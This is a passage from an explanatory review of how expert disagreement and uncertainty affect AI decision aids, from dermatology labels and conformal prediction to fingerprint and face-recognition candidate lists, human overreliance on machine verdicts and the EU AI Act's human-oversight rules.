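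One remedy is to judge each expert by the same standard as the model. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses cases that three dermatologists labelled independently, which makes it possible to leave one out and compare that person with the models. Only 78 of 318 suitable cases had labels that the researchers could separate back into three opinions. The dermatologists were less confident and agreed less on these 78 cases than on the rest, so the scores come from an unusually disputed sample.

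### Training a classifier on vote shares

A classifier can learn from the votes directly. Networks usually learn by reducing a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which for one case is

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the score that the classifier gives label k and $q_k$ is the target. With a majority label, the target is 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else. With vote shares, it is 0.6 and 0.4 for the second lesion. The loss then rewards different outputs:

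| Score for nevus | Loss with the majority label | Loss with vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The majority label pushes the score towards 100%. Vote shares make 60% the best possible output and penalise 99% heavily.

The first classifier's score therefore estimates the chance that nevus would win the vote, while the second's estimates the share of experts who would choose nevus. Suppose 1,000 lesions look alike and each got a 6 to 4 vote for nevus. A classifier that gives nevus 100% every time is perfectly calibrated against the majority labels, because nevus won every vote. It would pass the calibration checks in the first section.

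The share of experts who vote for a diagnosis can differ from the probability that it is correct. If four in ten dermatologists say melanoma, the chance of melanoma could be well above or below 40%, and only biopsies of similar lesions would show which. Comparing a vote share with the 1/21 biopsy threshold would wrongly treat the share as a calibrated probability.

Votes can also hide doubt that every expert shares. If ten dermatologists each think a lesion is 70% likely to be a nevus and 30% likely to be a melanoma, all ten will vote nevus, and the case will look unanimous. Asking experts for a ranked list or a probability avoids this.

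### When five of six dermatologists mention melanoma

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied a collection of skin photographs for which dermatologists had given ranked lists. The labels cover 419 conditions, and the reference comes from doctors' opinions of the photographs. For one patient, six dermatologists wrote:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Further choices |
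|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma, then melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical nevus |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Nevus, melanoma or bruising (tied) |
| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma or skin tag (tied) | None |
| 5 | Melanoma | None |
| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma, then nevus |

The standard way to combine such lists gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third 1/3, and splits the weight between tied diagnoses. It then adds up the weights and rescales them, which gives hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, 33% and melanoma 27%. Hemangioma becomes the reference label, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

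Even which condition ranks first depends on the formula. A dermatologist who lists three conditions in order contributes a total weight of 1.83, while one who lists only melanoma contributes 1. If every dermatologist had the same total weight, melanoma would rank first, by 32% to 30%.

The researchers compared two classifiers on this patient. The first listed atypical nevus, hemangioma and ordinary nevus, while the second listed hemangioma, ordinary nevus and melanoma. Both lists count as correct under ordinary top-3 scoring because they contain hemangioma, even though the first omits melanoma, the cancer that most of the panel was worried about.

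Stutz and colleagues replace the single reference label with many possible ones. A statistical model uses the six opinions to draw many plausible sets of shares. A classifier's score is the proportion of draws in which the leading condition is on its list. The first classifier scores 70% with one statistical model and 52% with another, while the second scores 100% and 99%.

This procedure mainly captures what the researchers call annotation uncertainty, which comes from having few or unreliable opinions. They distinguish it from inherent uncertainty, or case ambiguity, which remains because a photograph contains limited information. If every possible split of opinion among dermatologists is equally likely before the vote, a 6 to 4 vote for nevus gives a 73% chance that nevus is the more popular answer among all dermatologists. A 60 to 40 vote raises that to about 98%. The 90 extra votes would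 almost settle which label is more popular, but they wouldn't make the lesion less ambiguous.

How much to trust each opinion is itself a guess, so the researchers repeated their evaluation for a range of assumptions, using four classifiers trained on the combined shares. With a medium level of trust, they found:

- In at least a quarter of cases, the leading condition was clearly uncertain.
- One classifier's top-3 accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws.
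- Scoring against a single reference label usually overestimated accuracy, and it gave no hint of this variation.

Accuracy fell much further when a classifier's top two or three conditions had to match the experts' exactly, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. Exact matching is a harsh test because one missing condition counts as complete failure. But a hospital that wants to show reviewers alternatives should care how good the second and third labels are, and it could pick the wrong classifier if it chooses by ordinary accuracy.

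Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. For many patients, the dermatologists' lists included conditions from more than one risk group, so it was unclear whether the patient needed a specialist. The right label is uncertain far less often for everyday photographs. In a standard collection of 10,000 small test images with about 50 labels each, the researchers found only 178 whose leading label was less than 99% certain.

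### Prediction sets for disputed labels

Conformal prediction has the same problem. Its coverage guarantee applies to the labels the designer used for calibration, so calibrating on majority labels guarantees coverage of majority labels only. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the effect on 1,949 test cases from the same skin collection. They set a coverage target of 73%, about how often the classifier's top three included the majority label.

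They then counted how much of the experts' opinion each list included. For the 6 to 4 lesion, a list with only "nevus" would score 0.6, and a list with both labels would score 1. By this measure, the lists covered 62% instead of 73%. They left out some conditions that the experts considered highly plausible, including melanoma.

Their solution, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, changes the calibration step:

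1. For each calibration case, draw several labels at random in proportion to the experts' shares. Ten draws for the 6 to 4 lesion might give six nevi and four melanomas.
2. Compute a calibration score for each draw, as if each were a separate case. If the classifier gave nevus 90% and melanoma 10%, the scores are 0.10 six times and 0.90 four times.
3. Set the threshold from all the scores together.

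With majority labels, only the score of 0.10 would have counted, and the result would not have reflected the classifier's failure to account for melanoma. The new method reached the 73% target on average over 100 random splits of the data, and the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

In this experiment, both methods listed every condition whose score was above a single cut-off, and the new method differed only in using a lower one. A designer could get the same lists from majority labels by setting a higher coverage target, but wouldn't know how much higher to set it without the experts' individual opinions.

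The guarantee is also weaker than the measured result. Drawing several labels per case breaks a condition that conformal prediction relies on, and the researchers could prove only that the error rate is at most double the chosen rate. For a coverage target of 73%, that guarantees coverage of only 46%. Drawing one label per case restores the full guarantee but makes coverage vary more from one calibration to the next. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a different calculation that uses all the draws and guarantees the full target.

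No reviewers saw these lists. Longer lists made lay people less accurate in several of the earlier experiments, and dermatologists may or may not cope better with lists of four or five conditions. Reviewers also can't tell from a long list whether experts disagree about such lesions or the classifier is poor at recognising them.

### An assistant that points out disputed cases

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2020) tested a more explicit display in *Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis*. Experts reviewed and corrected an AI assistant's suggested labels for medical time series (recordings of body signals over time). A conventional assistant showed its labels with a numerical uncertainty estimate, while an "ambiguity-aware" one also highlighted the cases experts were likely to disagree on and gave arguments for the conflicting labels.

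Experts using the ambiguity-aware assistant reviewed a significantly larger share of the contentious cases. Some of the arguments they saw were chosen by experts and others were picked at random from guidelines, and the reviewers' accuracy in correcting labels depended on how relevant the arguments were. This suggests that the reviewers actually used the arguments. In the fake hotel review experiment described earlier, by contrast, highlighting random words helped almost as much as highlighting the important ones.

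The effect on trust is less clear. Schaekermann's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2020), concludes cautiously that this kind of assistant can help people decide which labels to check and which to trust. Checking more of the disputed cases is useful if reviewers take the time from easy ones, but it could do harm if they stop looking at unflagged cases, because a classifier can be wrong about a case all experts would agree on.

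The assistant was also simulated. The researchers built its flags and arguments from real discussions between experts, so the flags were based on disagreements that had already happened. A working system would have to predict disagreements from the recording. The software in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2023) could be a starting point. It gives a probability for each sleep stage in each short stretch of a recording, and the paper compares these probabilities with the opinions of 6 to 12 human scorers on 95 recordings.

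Collecting the reasons for a disagreement is more work than collecting votes, but it can change the outcome. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 experts hold structured discussions of sleep recordings, which produced 4,543 adjudicated cases. The discussions could significantly change measurements that affect treatment. According to the thesis, reading specialists' discussions also made ten medical generalists significantly more accurate on difficult cases.

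A more recent experiment in the same field, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), had eight sleep practitioners mark brief awakenings in three ways: by hand, with an AI that didn't explain its output, and with a transparent AI. When practitioners used the transparent AI as a final quality check, their results were about 30% better than with the unexplained AI. The experiment did not test the effect of telling practitioners which events were ambiguous.

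### Which message calls for which response

A display that only says "uncertain" leaves the reviewer to guess what to do. More specific messages point to specific actions:

| Message | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| "Dermatologists split 6 to 4 on lesions like this" | Look for new evidence, such as a biopsy or another photograph in three months |
| "Experts see the same features but apply different criteria" | Find out which criterion applies here, or ask a panel to decide |
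| "Few training images resemble this one" | Ignore the ranking and judge the case independently, or ask someone who knows rare lesions |

A second opinion is less useful when experts disagree about the right answer. If dermatologists split 6 to 4 on a lesion, two chosen at random have only a 52% chance of agreeing, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A colleague helps mainly by noticing something new or by making the case for the other label. But if the lesion is rare and most specialists would recognise it, one experienced colleague may be enough to settle the diagnosis.

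*Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguity in an item from disagreement between the people who judge it. More context can resolve ambiguity. For instance, people may change their minds about whether an online comment is toxic after reading the post it replied to. But it will not resolve disagreement between people who understand the comment in the same way but have different standards for what counts as toxic.

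*JUCAL* explains that the distinction can also help developers decide whether to collect more training cases or more information about each case, such as the patient's history.

### What clinicians say they want

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians what an AI prescribing system should show when it passes them a case. One scenario described a truly ambiguous case, and the other a case the model had too little information about. The survey did not use the technical names for these two kinds of uncertainty.

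| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Model knows too little |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation, only the clinical data | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Both shifts were statistically significant. About 60% of the clinicians said the two scenarios needed fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have handled them the same way. Even when the model had too little information, fewer than half wanted it to withhold its recommendation, and some asked for both displays.

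These are opinions about a system that acts on its own, mostly from people in one university hospital system. The clinicians did not use either display to make decisions, and in earlier experiments, how much people liked a list poorly predicted how much it helped them. Withholding a recommendation also has a risk, because clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues may have missed more diseases when the system hid its predictions. The display should therefore give the reason when it withholds a recommendation.

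When the clinician had agreed with the AI's prescription, respondents also held the clinician slightly more responsible for a bad outcome if the AI had given a low-confidence warning than if it had been confident (a difference of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5). Hullman and colleagues suggest that information about the limits of a model's knowledge may be particularly valuable to people who are liable for individual decisions. It has little value to them if they have no time to act on it.

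LaRocco and colleagues say that research had not examined whether clinicians act on the distinction when they receive a case. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) has a similar aim but compares displays that locate uncertainty at different levels of detail. Participants answered eight questions with help from a language model that showed uncertainty for individual words, for steps in its reasoning, for the whole answer, or not at all. The displays did not separate uncertainty due to ambiguous questions from uncertainty due to gaps in the model's training.

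### Can software tell the two apart?

Software may not be able to support such precise messages. The usual method, described in the first section, treats disagreement between networks as model uncertainty and the uncertainty within each network as case ambiguity. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) discusses an ensemble trained on ImageNet for which this separation failed. The two measures were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and they predicted disagreement between human labellers equally well.

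A display based on those measures might show "experts disagree about this case" when the uncertainty actually came from a gap in the training data. A reviewer might then order a biopsy for a lesion that any dermatologist could name. If the reviewer instead mistook a real dispute for a gap in the training data, they might dismiss a ranking that correctly reflected the dispute.

Designers can reduce this risk by showing what they counted. For example, reviewers could see "Of ten dermatologists who labelled the most similar lesion, six chose nevus and four melanoma" or "Only three training images closely resemble this one". Both are facts about the records. They depend on how the software measures similarity, but a hospital can check them against its own cases.

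## How do examiners use ranked candidates in fingerprint and face searches?

In the best-known experiment, fingerprint examiners spent more time on a matching print when it was at the top of the list than when it was lower down, and their few false identifications clustered near the top. But overall, they missed the matching print about as often when it was listed first as when it was listed last. People who check lists of faces make far more errors. In both fields, examiners often have to reject the whole list because the right person may not be on it.

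### When the right person may be missing

A search starts with a probe, such as a fingermark from a crime scene or a face from a security camera. The software scores each record in a database by its similarity to the probe, sorts the records by score and shows an examiner the highest-scoring candidates.

A candidate list resembles a top-k list in which every person in the database is a label. A skin-lesion classifier has a label for almost every lesion a clinic sees, but the person who left a fingermark may not be in the database. The software returns a full list anyway, because some records always score higher than the rest. The scores measure similarity and don't have to add up to 1, so a score of 98 out of 100 does not mean a 98% chance of a match.

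White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used software that had put a matching photograph among its top eight candidates in about 90% of benchmark searches. Everyone sought in that benchmark had a photograph in the database. If only half of them had one, about 45% of the lists would contain a match. White and colleagues also cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Even if every fraudster already held a passport under another name, only about one list in 444 would contain a match, and staff should reject every candidate on the other 443. A strict design that forces the reviewer to choose a listed candidate would therefore be unusable for passport searches.

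Larger databases contain more look-alikes. Suppose one print in a million resembles a certain mark closely enough to mislead an examiner. If the police compare the mark with one innocent suspect's print, the risk of such a resemblance is one in a million. A database of 20 million prints would contain about 20 such prints, and the software is built to find them. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, argue that examiners should adjust how much similarity they require when a candidate comes from a search. They found no guidance on this from professional bodies or the dozens of laboratories they looked at.

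The FBI made this kind of error after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Its examiners identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as the source of a print from the investigation, and the bureau arrested him. It released him after Spanish police matched the print to another man. Dror and Wertheim partly blame the remarkable similarity of the two prints, and say the FBI could find such a close look-alike only because its system searched tens of millions of prints. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that face searches have also contributed to wrongful arrests.

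### Moving the matching fingerprint

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a candidate's rank affects examiners. The researchers added 3,680 candidate lists to the normal casework of 23 working fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. The lists came from searches for 160 marks of medium or low quality and had 10 or 20 candidates each. The examiners had to judge every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, a total of 55,200 comparisons.

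About half of the lists contained the matching print. The researchers varied its position, so that different examiners saw the same pair of prints at different ranks. Dror and Wertheim's report on the project gives the share of matching prints that examiners excluded or called inconclusive:

| Position of the matching print | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second (of 10) or third (of 20) | 28.3% |
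| Eighth (of 10) or fifteenth (of 20) | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was ranked first than when it was ranked lower. They also missed more matches in quick comparisons, especially when the matching print was not ranked first. In the fitted model, assuming its logarithms are natural, halving the comparison time raises the odds of a miss by about 24% for a matching print ranked first and about 50% for one ranked lower.

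The link between time and misses is only a correlation. An examiner who sees little in common between two prints will finish quickly and will also tend to miss the match. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners over 1,444 difficult comparisons. Misses were again associated with shorter comparisons and with fewer regions of the print visited, but this doesn't establish the direction of cause. The abstract of the 2012 article reports that position affected misses but omits that the effect depended on how long the examiner took.

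False identifications were rare (49 in 55,200 comparisons), and most were of the first or second candidate on the list. In 37 of the 49, the examiner had marked more than one print on the list as a match. Since a list could contain only one match, these errors were probably slips such as a double click. The other 12 also clustered near the top of the list.

Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity alone cannot explain the clustering, because some examiners chose a wrong print near the top when the real match was further down. The study's design weakens this argument. The researchers inserted the matching print into lists that the software had ranked, so the wrong candidates near the top were also the closest look-alikes. An examiner who failed to recognise the real match, as happened more than a quarter of the time, might have picked the closest look-alike wherever it appeared in the list.

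Two further experiments in the same report are a better test, because the researchers randomized the order of some lists but still showed the scores. In one, random order raised the odds of a miss by about 47% (p = 0.004), and false identifications again clustered at the top of the list. In the other, random order had no overall effect on misses (p = 0.57), and the matching print's position had no overall effect on misses or time. Spreading the scores further apart had no overall effect on misses in either experiment. So rank can affect examiners, but the effect on time, the clearest finding of the first experiment, did not recur in the last one.

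### Half of the face lists wrong

White and colleagues tested how well people check lists of faces. For each of a set of real Australian passport applications, they searched a database of more than a million passport photographs and kept the eight most similar faces. For half of the applicants, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. They showed the eight faces in random order, so the results measure the task's difficulty without any influence from rank.

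In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second compared three groups, with up to 18 seconds for each list:

| Group | People | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

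The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day at work, yet they did no better than untrained people. The specialists did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they chose somebody else about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups, but were just as likely to say the applicant was absent. They seem to be better at telling similar faces apart, which protects innocent look-alikes.

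It isn't clear that training made the specialists more skilled than the other staff. They also worked alongside other specialists, may have received feedback, and may have stayed in the job because they were good at it. Years of service had no measurable relation to accuracy among either passport staff or specialists. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend testing people before giving them this work. Many users have no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

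White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark accuracy to estimate how well software and staff perform together. This estimate is too simple, because their accuracy figure averages equal numbers of lists with and without a match. If staff were wrong on half of all lists in daily work, they would flag about half of all honest applicants, and no passport office could function that way. Staff presumably choose a face much less often when matches are rare, and so miss more of the real ones. White and colleagues cite laboratory work on photo-ID checks in which people missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rare.

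### A verdict beside the faces

Many systems also display a score or a verdict. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person. Some volunteers saw no verdict. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and the researchers told them that either a computer or a human had made the decision. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

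| Label shown | Called a matching pair the same | Called a non-matching pair the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of this pattern. A label could make people worse at telling faces apart, or it could change how much similarity they require before they say "same". If H is the share of matching pairs that people call the same, F is the share of non-matching pairs, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

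$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

d′ measures how well people tell the faces apart, and c measures how much similarity they require to call them the same. With the "same" label, d′ was 1.24 and c was 0.05. With the "different" label, d′ was 1.38 and c was 0.27. The difference in d′ was within the margin of error, but the ranges for c did not overlap. The volunteers apparently still looked at the faces but needed less similarity to call them the same when the label was "same".

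More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%), yet both sources influenced the volunteers equally. The paper describes this influence as a full step on the response scale, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found the same bias, and it was stronger when masks made the faces harder to compare. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested a more realistic aid. Its 129 participants judged each pair of faces without help, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The verdicts made people more accurate, most of all when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But people with help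 were less accurate on average than the system alone, and when the system was wrong, they were less accurate than they had been without help. An earlier version with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

Stewart and Kukucka used lists instead of pairs, showing 149 lay people a suspect's face and three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. The candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84 that had nothing to do with their faces. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the similarity of the highest-scoring candidate at 4.2 on average and that of the lowest-scoring candidate at 3.2. The scores did not affect whom they accused, as each candidate received about a third of the choices. The highest score always appeared first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of list position.

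About three-quarters of the participants accused one of the three innocent candidates. In a second task, invented biographies replaced the scores, and 57% accused someone. Just over half of those accusations were against the candidate whose biography mentioned convictions for similar crimes. This suggests that showing a criminal record beside a photograph is more likely to mislead people than showing a score, although the two tasks used different faces, all White in one and all Black in the other.

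### Changing what the examiner sees

Hiding the scores should stop them from influencing how an examiner sees a face. There is little evidence that it would prevent wrong identifications, since scores did not change the accusations in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment or the overall rate of misses among fingerprint examiners. A good score is also informative. Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise in which the examiner records a decision, then sees the score and documents any change. Delaying the score may have a drawback too, since the veterinary radiologists who answered first also followed the network less often when it was right.

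Shuffling the candidates would remove the effect of rank. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) say that one police fingerprint unit is considering shuffling the list and removing the score, but they want more research first. Dror and Wertheim also think it is too early to recommend shuffling, because most real matches come first on the list and the ranking may save time. The saving depends on whether the laboratory lets examiners stop at the first identification. If it does, an examiner would need about ten comparisons on average to reach the match in a shuffled list of 20, but often only one in a ranked list. If the examiner must compare all 20, or if there is no match, shuffling adds no comparisons.

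The experiment in which random order increased misses is poor evidence against shuffling. Examiners still saw scores, but the scores were no longer beside the prints they belonged to, so a matching print often had a misleadingly low score. In a fair test, examiners would not see the scores and would be told that the order was random.

A shorter list has fewer look-alikes. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which longer lists of faces made people less accurate, and they say real systems often return dozens or even hundreds of candidates. But shortening the list also removes the right person in some searches, and the examiner then can't identify them. The fingerprint examiners missed about as many matches on lists of 20 as on lists of 10, though they spent less time on each matching print in the longer lists. An agency could choose the length by using past searches to measure how many matches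 each extra candidate adds.

In a blind second examination, another examiner compares the prints or faces without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The main support for this practice is evidence that knowing a conclusion can influence people's judgments. Howard and colleagues found that a verdict from a human influenced people as much as one from a computer. *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) found that background information biased novices who were checking fingerprint comparisons.

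Even a blind check will miss errors that both examiners are likely to make. Suppose an examiner wrongly identifies 1% of non-matching candidates. If a second examiner's errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same candidate in 0.01% of cases. But suppose all the errors come from the 2% of candidates who are close look-alikes, each of whom fools half of all examiners. Both examiners would be wrong in 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often. A second examination also won't catch missed matches if the agency orders one only after an identification.

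Stewart and Kukucka describe another safeguard, which is to add people to the candidate list who could not have committed the crime, such as similar-looking people who died before it happened. On an ordinary list, every candidate is a possible suspect, so the agency may never discover a wrong choice. If an examiner picks someone known to be innocent, the agency learns of the error at once and can use such cases to estimate how often its examiners are wrong. The drawback is a longer list with more look-alikes.

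### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera.

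The European Commission's *Article 14* page says the people in charge must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. For a candidate list, overriding has to include an easy way to reject everybody on it. Knowing about the risk of overreliance may not help much by itself. Hua and colleagues told participants exactly how often the system was right, and its errors still misled them. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen verdicts despite instructions to ignore them.

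An additional rule in *Article 14 Human Oversight* bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. One of them may be the person who operates the system, according to a recital on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An agency might comply even if the second person knows the first one's answer, because the rule does not explicitly require a blind check.

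The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt police searches, in which a false identification can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.
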